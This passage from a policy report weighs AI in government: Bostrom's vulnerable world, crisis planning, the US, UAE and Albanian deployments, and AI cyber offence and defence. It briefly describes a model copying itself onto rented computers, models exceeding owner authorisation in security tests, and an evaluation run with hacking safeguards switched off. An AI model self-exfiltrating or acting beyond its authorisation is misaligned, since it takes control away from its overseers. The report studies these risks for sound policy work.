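The most extreme argument for a faster state concerns technologies that don't exist yet. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

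Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

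Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method. The state couldn't restrict the materials because they are everywhere, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. The state would have to stop each attacker during preparation, which may take only an afternoon.

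A little arithmetic shows how good the police would have to be. If N people could carry out an attack, a share r of them want to, and the police stop a share q of those, then

expected successful attacks = N × r × (1 − q)

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At one in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 attackers. Police who stopped 99% of them would still let 80 through. To expect less than one success, they would have to miss fewer than one attacker in 8,000.

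Bostrom doubts that persuading people out of such motives would help much, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude across a range of three to six, halving the number of attackers removes only 5–10% of the risk, since halving is a change of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. This matches Bostrom's estimate. By the same reasoning, a police force that stops half the attackers also removes only 5–10% of the risk, so the argument supports near-perfect interception but gives little support to a moderate increase in surveillance.

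To show what near-perfect interception might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Apart from the danger of despotism, false alarms would be a serious problem. If the system wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have 800,000 innocent people to check.

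Fast policing would also address only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. In another, a new weapon gives states an incentive to strike first. In a third, millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. Preventing either of these requires states to cooperate, which better policing at home doesn't achieve. The fourth is an accident that nobody foresaw. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and deliberately leaves the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance for others to weigh.

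The astronomer Ćirković objects to two of its premises in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. One is that invention is like a random draw. Technologies grow out of earlier ones through long testing, so Ćirković thinks researchers could map the possibilities and identify dangerous branches in advance. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everybody. Bostrom already favours some measures of this sort, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A full map would be risky, however, because attackers could also use it to find dangerous technologies.

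Ćirković also denies that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises people in a similar way, so intensive surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, but the possibility matters. If surveillance made r ten times larger, a system that stopped 80% of attackers would double the number of successful attacks, while one that stopped 99% would still cut it by 90%. His objection is therefore strongest against the imperfect systems that governments are likely to build.

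### Capacity or automation?

A government that can't cope needs more capacity, but not necessarily more automation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats state capacity as the bottleneck in AI crises. For example, new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but a report only helps if someone in government can act on it.

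Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would have to be able to do in each of 28 varied scenarios, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and could it legally order the computers' owner to shut them down? For each capability, raters judge whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it, then score its effectiveness and side effects. This method avoids predicting which crisis will come. Britain's risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't fit COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

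The team has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are illustrative. Getting institutions to work together, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system's deployment.

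Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready 28% of the time. Perfecting one would raise that to 31%, so an agency that bought a superb detection system and neglected the rest would gain very little.

Mengesha and colleagues would start by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allies. Both steps are cheap and require no AI. Bullock and colleagues' account of the early 20th century offers a historical parallel. When industrial workers gained the power to organise on a mass scale, democracies adapted by creating new institutions, such as social security and formal collective bargaining, rather than by speeding up the old ones.

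Automation becomes necessary when the work is too fast or too much for any affordable number of officials, and the government can't acceptably reduce it. Bostrom's panopticon would meet that condition, and defence against automated cyberattacks may too. A social court could probably manage without automation, given more judges, shorter submissions and better first decisions by the benefits office.

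Even where automation is the right answer, governments need capacity to use it, so those that most need help are likely to find it hardest to use. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that results depend less on model quality than on whether an organisation changes its structure and routines. In Britain, *Fault Lines* (2026) found that many obstacles to responsible AI were "not AI problems" but older ones, such as underfunding and uneven digital skills. It also found that only councils with enough capacity could realistically follow best practice.

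Vaintrob's best argument for automation in particular is that governments will probably adopt it anyway, and may do so in a panic. After a conspicuous failure, an agency might install powerful systems with little testing and depend heavily on their suppliers. Vaintrob suggests keeping teams of outside experts on standby, but they would still need clearances and would have to learn the agency's systems during a crisis. An agency that had already tried AI on low-stakes work, with its own technical staff and usable data, would have a much better idea of which systems not to turn on.

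## How much of government runs on AI now?

Nearly every government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an article by the organisation's Working Group on Agentic AI in Government. Adoption can mean a city chatbot that explains bin collections or ministry software that stops people's payments. To know how much of government runs on AI, we have to separate the systems that governments have announced from those they are testing and those in daily use, and ask whether each system advises an official, acts while somebody watches, or acts alone.

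The working group's members come from several governments that are already dealing with AI agents. They describe an arrangement in which a person sets the goal and boundaries but doesn't direct each step, and they think the technology is developing faster than its safeguards. They write for themselves, not the OECD. They say they want to understand what governing with agents should look like in practice, which suggests that few of their governments have agents doing much of the work yet.

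### What American agencies use AI for

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, so they are easier to study than most. The version updated in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses, according to Caputo. Agencies classed 445 of these, about one in eight, as "high-impact", which brings extra safeguards. The label applies to AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

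We can't tell from the inventory's total how much of the government's work AI does, because a tool that three people use to tidy up transcripts counts as one use, the same as a system that checks every traveller at an airport. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, which by Vaintrob's figures accounts for most federal AI contracts.

Many civilian uses help an official find something. Patent examiners use AI search to look for earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a statistical model over patients' records to find the veterans at highest risk of suicide, and a clinician then reviews each case and decides whether to get in touch. A fallible system suits this task because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed case. Software that automatically opens tax audits is different, because the taxpayer then has to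 deal with the audit.

Caputo points out that agencies reported these uses in the same two years that the White House ordered large staff cuts and made career officials easier to dismiss. If an experienced examiner leaves and the replacement doesn't know enough to disagree with an advisory system, the system's advice becomes the decision in practice, although its inventory entry stays the same.

Governments also use AI in purchasing more for preparation than for action. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD survey of AI systems in procurement, which found that 54% supported planning before a tender, 31% supported the tender itself, and only 4% helped with operations. Brazil's federal comptroller, for example, has a system called Alice that looks for signs of fraud in ongoing tenders.

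### How much time do assistants save?

The AI that most civil servants encounter is probably a general office assistant. In a trial in the last three months of 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside ordinary office programs. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. Across 20,000 people, that would equal nearly 1,200 full-time staff. But people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and the figure doesn't measure whether the work got better.

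Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial in the same months, with 1,000 Copilot licences, and watched some people do set tasks with and without it. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, though they saved very little time on the emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. In its 2025 evaluation, the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

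The Excel result is probably out of date, because models have improved a lot since 2024. The gap between saving time and getting more done may last longer, because a letter finished early may still have to wait for a manager's signature. It is also hard to shift time to the step where work piles up when a thousand people each save only a few minutes.

### The UAE's plan to run half its government on agents

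The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for much more than office assistance. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". During those two years, the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents.

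In May, the Cabinet approved the first services for conversion. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists four categories, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but doesn't name the services. The Cabinet also launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, and told each ministry to form a team that would set its own targets and indicators.

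In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop to start the "strategic" part of the project, which covers work such as policymaking, forecasting and measuring performance. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), which carries a state news agency report, gives the project's guiding principle as "human leads, AI enables". Officials also discussed how to classify tasks and stop different bodies from duplicating each other's work.

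On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Ministries can use FedAI to build and run agents on secure government systems instead of each buying its own. Two days later the government named its first 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The government was still setting up the shared platform about 30% of the way through the two years.

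None of these announcements includes a measured result, such as how many services agents already run, how much time people have saved or how often the agents make mistakes. That isn't very surprising seven months into a two-year plan, and the government says it will assess performance before expanding the programme. But until it publishes results, the programme isn't evidence that agents make a government faster, let alone that they make anyone safer.

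The November strategy does contain numerical targets (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The government wants to cut the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies by at least 50%. This is a good target because anyone can check it, provided the government records how long each service takes today and counts the applicant's whole wait.

Another target, to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%, is harder to interpret. An office that already gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate. If the target means 90% fewer errors, the office would have to cut its mistakes from 50 per thousand decisions to five. To check whether it had, someone would have to decide a sample of the cases again.

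"Half" is ambiguous too. Suppose a ministry runs 100 services, and ten of them receive 90% of all applications. The ministry could meet the target by automating 50 services that hardly anyone uses. If it automated only the ten busy ones, it would change most people's dealings with the ministry but fall 40 services short of the target. A minister whose job depends on the speed of adoption, and whose own team chooses the indicators, will be tempted to start with the services that are easiest to automate.

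It also isn't clear how independently the agents will act. In April Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", which is full autonomy. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* described agents working "with limited supervision", and the principle from the August workshop sounds closer to human approval. Each description could be true of different tasks. A system can probably renew an undisputed trade licence by itself, but cancelling someone's residence permit is more likely to need human approval. If the government publishes its classification of tasks, we will learn more about the programme from it than from the 50% figure.

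Residents will notice the change most through Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027. Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls it the unified and exclusive platform for the government's services. A single platform is convenient because people don't have to know which ministry they need. But if Mira is the only platform, a fault in it could block every service at once, and people who can't use it would need another way to get services.

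### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of public procurement, and officials said it would make tenders "100% corruption-free".

People do use Diella as a chatbot. Transitions' *Albania's AI Turn* (2026) reports the government's figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents issued before the promotion. A headline in 24 Orë's *Asistenti virtual i e-Albania-s me rreth 3 milionë ndërveprime* put the interactions at about 3 million by July 2026, more than one for every resident. However, an interaction may be a single question, and the earlier figures work out to 27 interactions for each document. Many users may only have wanted information, but the counts don't show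 how many got what they came for.

As a minister, Diella has no power to decide anything. Rama's office told the journalists in writing that Diella "does not make administrative or legal decisions autonomously", and that whoever uses it to reach a final decision remains responsible. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert who spoke to DW, saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. Brojka concluded in May 2026 that the state would buy a different system for procurement, and called the announcements about Diella borderline public relations.

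By November, Rama was planning a larger role for Diella. In a speech that the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather paperwork. It would also oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions.

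Reports differ on when this will happen. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, is aiming for autumn of the following year, while an October headline from Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports only that she promised a start in the autumn. The later date seems much more likely, since Rama was only about to begin building in November.

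Filling in forms from public registers is a sensible use of AI, and it would probably help small firms most. The law already allows more. According to Brojka, 2024 amendments let AI help draft requests for bids, support electronic auctions, monitor contracts, and automatically freeze or unfreeze a tender after a complaint. Freezing a tender affects every bidder, even if a person later picks the winner. The amendments don't settle who would be liable if the system went wrong. Brojka also warns that a model trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly.

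The people who run the system could also corrupt it. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that the investigation was still open in August 2026, that none of the accused had been indicted, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, an agency that controls the software, data and logs could alter what an "incorruptible" system recommends, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

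Rama also said in his speech that the share of state contracts Albania awarded through direct negotiation, with no competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Diella, the AI minister, can't have caused the fall, because it had no working role in awarding contracts. The figures don't prove that corruption fell as much, since a formally open tender can still be rigged.

Albania's other big AI project has had less publicity abroad and may affect more people. The government is installing 2,239 cameras that read number plates and 2,602 that monitor traffic, under a $113.6 million deal with the UAE company Presight. Rama says they will make it very difficult to move around the streets to commit a crime. The police told Transitions that their cameras are standard and have no facial recognition, while the prime minister's website calls them "smart". The data protection commissioner's office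 said nobody had assessed the project's effect on privacy beforehand.

Outsiders can't tell whether these cameras only record, alert an officer or do something more. Albania has no inventory comparable to the American one. AKSHI said it doesn't track which institutions use AI or biometric cameras, and it keeps no list of the systems in operation.

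## Can AI defend a country's networks at machine speed?

Cyber defence is the clearest case for automated government because the attack and most of the response are software. A machine could in principle detect an intruder, judge the danger and cut off the affected computers within seconds, whereas in a flood or a strike somebody eventually has to drive a truck or close a valve. A government also can't slow attackers down the way a court overwhelmed by AI-written claims can set a page limit.

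### How fast do intruders move?

In an article published on 7 July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that AI has cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). This work includes surveying a target and searching for weaknesses, so the claim is a rough guide to preparation time, not a measurement of whole attacks.

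A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, provides better figures. AISI spent five months building an imitation company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than AISI's earlier test networks and, unlike them, no weakness planted for the models to find. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

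Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

These times are much longer than "machine speed" suggests. A single step may take seconds, but a security team that noticed the fastest intruder after an hour would still have had four hours to stop it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists the absence of defenders among the test's limits, along with the network's small size, its lack of real users, and a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The test measures how quickly a model can break into an unguarded network, so it doesn't show whether the model could get past people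 who were looking for it.

The NCSC published its assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day, 1 December. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards, but it expects such attacks to be detectable. It doesn't think the results prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expects similar abilities to reach open models, which anyone can download and run, during 2027.

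Criminals already use AI agents in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) attributes these incidents to software in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. CISA finds that this software makes intrusions faster and more numerous, but doesn't say how long they take.

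The NCSC says Britain has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the flood of newly discovered flaws. Both could be true if attackers are using AI mostly on old flaws. The NCSC's evidence fits that explanation, since none of the weaknesses in its incidents was new and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools are also "noisy", meaning easy to detect, though future ones may not be.

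Some security specialists think the talk of machine speed is overdone. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread from network to network in 2017 with no human help. It reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because somebody activated its kill switch. This is a fair objection to treating automatic attacks as new, but WannaCry relied on a single flaw, for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. The models in the Zero Energy test were slower than WannaCry, but they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built their own tools and could try something else when the first idea failed.

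They are also cheap enough to run in bulk, since a thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000. Analysts can follow one five-hour intrusion but not a hundred at once, so the case for automated defence probably depends more on the number of attacks than on each attack's speed.

### What would Cyber Shield do?

Britain plans to defend its networks with a national system called Cyber Shield. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced it in April 2026, and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave more detail the next month. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services among the sectors the system would protect. The government wants to prevent attacks like the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the economy an estimated £1.5 billion.

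The design pairs "red" AI agents, which probe a network for weaknesses as an attacker would, with "blue" agents, which defend it in real time. Human security teams already divide the work this way, but according to Computer Weekly, the agents do it much faster.

The NCSC lists six functions that the system would need, and a hypothetical attack on a water company shows how they would fit together:

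1. A national scanner checks the internet addresses of critical British organisations and finds that the company has left a vulnerable remote-access system exposed.
2. The company's agents investigate, find the flaw and repair it without waiting for a person.
3. Those agents belong to a federation. Each organisation controls its own, but they can communicate securely with the others.
4. Other companies' agents use the shared warning to look for the same intruder and contain it.
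5. An automated national process blocks the web domains and networks that the attacker is using.
6. All of this depends on AI that is reliable enough to run on working systems and can explain what it did.

National scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC admits that some functions need significant research progress first.

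The organisations that own the networks would control the agents, so a water company would decide what its own agent may do. This is sensible, because the company knows which pumps it can't switch off and has to answer to its customers if the taps run dry. But leaving these decisions to each organisation also limits how fast the country can respond. Suppose 40 companies use the same vulnerable product, and 30 of them have authorised automatic repair. A warning reaches all 40 in seconds, but the other ten can't start repairs until somebody reads it.

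Blocking a domain nationally affects everyone, including any legitimate business that uses it, so individual network owners can't make that decision separately. A national body would need the authority to impose the block and a quick way to lift it if it was a mistake.

Under Keast-Butler's timetable, the system would be running within five years, by about 2031. In its July plan, the NCSC gave no dates and promised only to "test, iterate, scale", starting with defenders in government and critical sectors. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a progression from identifying threats to automated repair, and CPO Magazine also expects detection to come first because existing tools can do it. Automated repair, which would most need machine speed, would therefore come last.

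Besides its forecast about open models in 2027, the NCSC warned in November in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If these forecasts are right, the country will face at least two years of such attacks before Cyber Shield is finished.

Britain also can't build all of it alone. The NCSC wants to work with leading AI companies, whose tools would need to read the source code and plans of critical systems. An attacker who broke into one of these suppliers might learn more than one who broke into the water company. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that a supplier's own security, staff vetting and future owners would become matters of national security.

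### Why can't defenders use agents as freely as attackers?

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, the Five Eyes intelligence allies, jointly warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that adversaries already use AI to move faster and "defenders must do the same".

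In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defenders can't work at machine speed. He opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

Attackers can usually tell whether something worked. A method of breaking in either succeeds or fails, and malicious software either contacts its operator or doesn't, so an AI agent can try something, see that it failed and try again. Defenders don't get this feedback, because when they see no sign of an intrusion, the defence may have worked, nobody may have attacked, or the intruder may be good at hiding.

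A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can disrupt a live system that people are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives Chismon's examples: a software fix that takes down the connection staff use to work remotely, or a firewall rule that stops part of the business from functioning. Some company directors would see little difference between an attack that shuts down their computers and a botched defence that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

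Repetition makes this asymmetry worse. If an attacking agent succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300, which can be all it needs. If a defensive agent breaks something in 1% of its repairs, it has the same chance of causing at least one outage in 300, so even a 99% success rate may not be enough for the defender.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Using AI to summarise reports about new threats is low risk on all five criteria, since an analyst can ignore a bad summary, while letting it rewrite the firewall rules of every hospital in a region is high risk on most of them. An AI agent may also do more than its owner authorised,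 as several companies' models did in security tests last summer.

Part of this asymmetry might shrink if the defender has an accurate copy of the network. An agent can then try a repair on the copy first and see whether anything breaks, which gives it the kind of clear signal that attackers get. A modern cloud service can often do this, but a hospital with 20-year-old equipment from a dozen suppliers probably can't. Chismon still regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it.

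### What would a false alarm cost a hospital?

Suppose at three in the morning, software on a hospital's network detects an account copying an unusual number of files from the blood-testing laboratory. An intruder may be preparing to encrypt the files and demand a ransom, or an engineer may be running a late backup. The software can disconnect the laboratory immediately, or it can wake an analyst, who will need 20 minutes to find out which it is.

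If it disconnects the laboratory by mistake, doctors have to get test results by phone and on paper for four hours. Some results come late, and a few may end up in the wrong patient's notes. If an intruder encrypts the files, the same disruption lasts about 500 hours, or three weeks.

Waiting does harm only if the intruder finishes during the 20 minutes. Assume the alarm is equally likely to sound at any point in the intrusion. The rule for acting without waiting, which compares the cost of a false alarm with the extra loss from delay, then gives a different answer for each speed of attack:

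| Length of the whole intrusion | Chance it finishes during the check | Expected extra disruption from waiting | Disconnect at once if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 100% | 500 hours | 0.8% |
| 5 hours 18 minutes (fastest Zero Energy run) | 6% | 31 hours | 11% |
| 15.4 hours (median GPT-6.2 Astra run) | 2% | 11 hours | 27% |

At the speeds AISI measured, the software should usually wait for the analyst unless an intrusion is fairly likely. But if an intruder needs only 20 minutes, even a 1% chance of an intrusion justifies disconnecting the laboratory.

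This assumes there is an analyst to wake. If nobody looks at the alarm until eight o'clock, the wait is five hours, and an intruder as quick as the fastest Zero Energy run will finish first 94% of the time. The threshold then falls back to 0.8%. A hospital with no night cover therefore has about as much reason to automate as one that faces a 20-minute attack, though it could also pay somebody to be on call.

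False alarms are likely to be common. If the software raises 1,000 such alarms a year and one is real, each alarm has a 0.1% chance of being real, which is below every threshold in the table. Disconnecting the laboratory each time would prevent at most 500 hours of disruption and keep the laboratory offline for about 4,000 hours, nearly half the year.

The software could suspend the suspicious account instead. If a mistaken suspension harms the hospital as much as three minutes' disruption would, suspending accounts is worthwhile against the 20-minute intruder even when only one alarm in 1,000 is real. But it would fail against an intruder who had a second account, so the hospital would still need the analyst.

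For electricity substations, the worst case is many false alarms at once. Disconnecting a substation's control computers may leave the power flowing, but the control room might no longer be able to see or switch the equipment, and the company would have to send an engineer. The company can cope with one such mistake, but it may not have enough engineers if 50 substations use the same model or their agents all act on the same false report. The real-time sharing planned for Cyber Shield would help false warnings spread as well as true ones. An attacker who couldn't get into the network could even fake the signs of an intrusion so that the defence causes a blackout.

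### Authorising action before the attack

CISA's alert recommends a more modest way to gain time, in which organisations designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes this as a call for "advance authorization". The hospital's managers would decide in advance under what conditions to disconnect the laboratory, and staff would practise doing it. The analyst on call at three in the morning would then only have to judge whether those conditions were met, without having to find a director to give permission.

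This keeps a person in charge while removing most of the clearance time. It probably suits the intrusions that agencies now see, which either take hours or are easy to notice early. It wouldn't stop attacks that are over in a few minutes. For those, the hospital would have to let software take at least some preapproved actions itself.

Much of CISA's other advice makes either choice less harmful. Dividing a network into segments limits how far an intruder can go and means a false alarm disconnects one laboratory rather than the whole hospital. Keeping activity logs on a separate, protected system lets the analyst check an alarm quickly and makes it harder for the intruder to erase the evidence. CISA also tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, which are signs of an automated attack.

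Most of the Five Eyes statement likewise covers familiar measures. It asks leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes sooner, replace outdated equipment, restrict access and rehearse their response. The signatories admit that "these actions are not new". *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to assume that somebody will get in, which makes containment and recovery as important as keeping intruders out.

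### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

AI is already helping developers find large numbers of software flaws and write patches (updates) to repair them. According to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand in one month. This is probably the best evidence that AI is improving defence on a large scale, though a patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

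For a flaw that becomes public when its patch does, the period of danger is roughly:

time exposed = time to install the patch − time attackers need to exploit the flaw

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. Even if the hospital then halves its patching time to 15 days, it is exposed for 14 days, four more than before AI sped up the attackers.

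The NCSC now wants organisations to patch their internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. This is hard to reconcile with Chismon's warning about patches that break things. The remote-work connection in his example is internet-facing, and the NCSC also suggests moving many other systems behind such connections, so a bad patch there would lock staff out of more systems. An organisation can safely patch within hours only if it can test and undo patches quickly, and many can't yet do either.

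Finding more flaws can leave an organisation worse off. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's warning to teams that have no process for managing what an AI model finds. Sorting through hundreds of minor flaws takes time away from fixing the serious ones, and anyone who steals a list of unfixed flaws can use it to attack the organisation.

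Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, run by the NCSC and the science ministry, is also exploring how to use advanced models safely in cyber defence across government, according to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. To measure how much protection the models give, the centre would have to not only count the flaws they find but also estimate how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found, and record how long the fixes took and whether any of the fixes caused an outage.

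Old systems are the hardest to protect this way. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to expect patches for "decades of technical debt", the problems that build up when maintenance is put off. When a manufacturer has stopped supporting a product, there may be no patch to install. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC advises replacing it or taking it offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

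## Does faster warning or response reduce harm in disasters, epidemics and policing?

A faster warning about a flood or a shooting helps only if somebody acts on it, so response times are poor evidence of protection. Better evidence comes from comparing deaths, losses or crimes with what would probably have happened without the faster system. Researchers can rarely make this comparison for disasters, because they can't observe the same disaster without the warning. They know more about policing because cities often introduce equipment one district at a time, so researchers can compare districts that have it with districts that don't.

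### Earthquakes and tsunamis

Earthquake warning systems detect an earthquake that has begun and send a message ahead of the worst shaking. The first waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and do little damage, while the stronger waves behind them travel at about 3.5. The strong waves take roughly 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If sensors and software need eight seconds to recognise the earthquake, people there get about 20 seconds' warning. The places that shake hardest are often too close to be warned. The strong waves reach a town 20 kilometres away in under six seconds, before the system has recognised the earthquake.

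Twenty seconds is too short for an official to approve a response, so operators connect earthquake alerts directly to machines that brake trains, stop lifts at the nearest floor and open fire station doors. When a huge earthquake struck north-eastern Japan in 2011, the railway's sensors cut the power to its bullet trains, which began braking before the strongest shaking. None carrying passengers derailed, although an empty test train did. This is encouraging, but the railway had also reinforced its viaducts, and we don't know how many trains would have derailed at full speed. In 2004 a bullet train close to the epicentre of another earthquake had hardly any time to brake and derailed.

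False alarms in these systems have usually caused little disruption. In January 2018, Japanese software wrongly identified two small earthquakes in different regions as one large one and sent an alert to the Tokyo area. Some trains stopped briefly.

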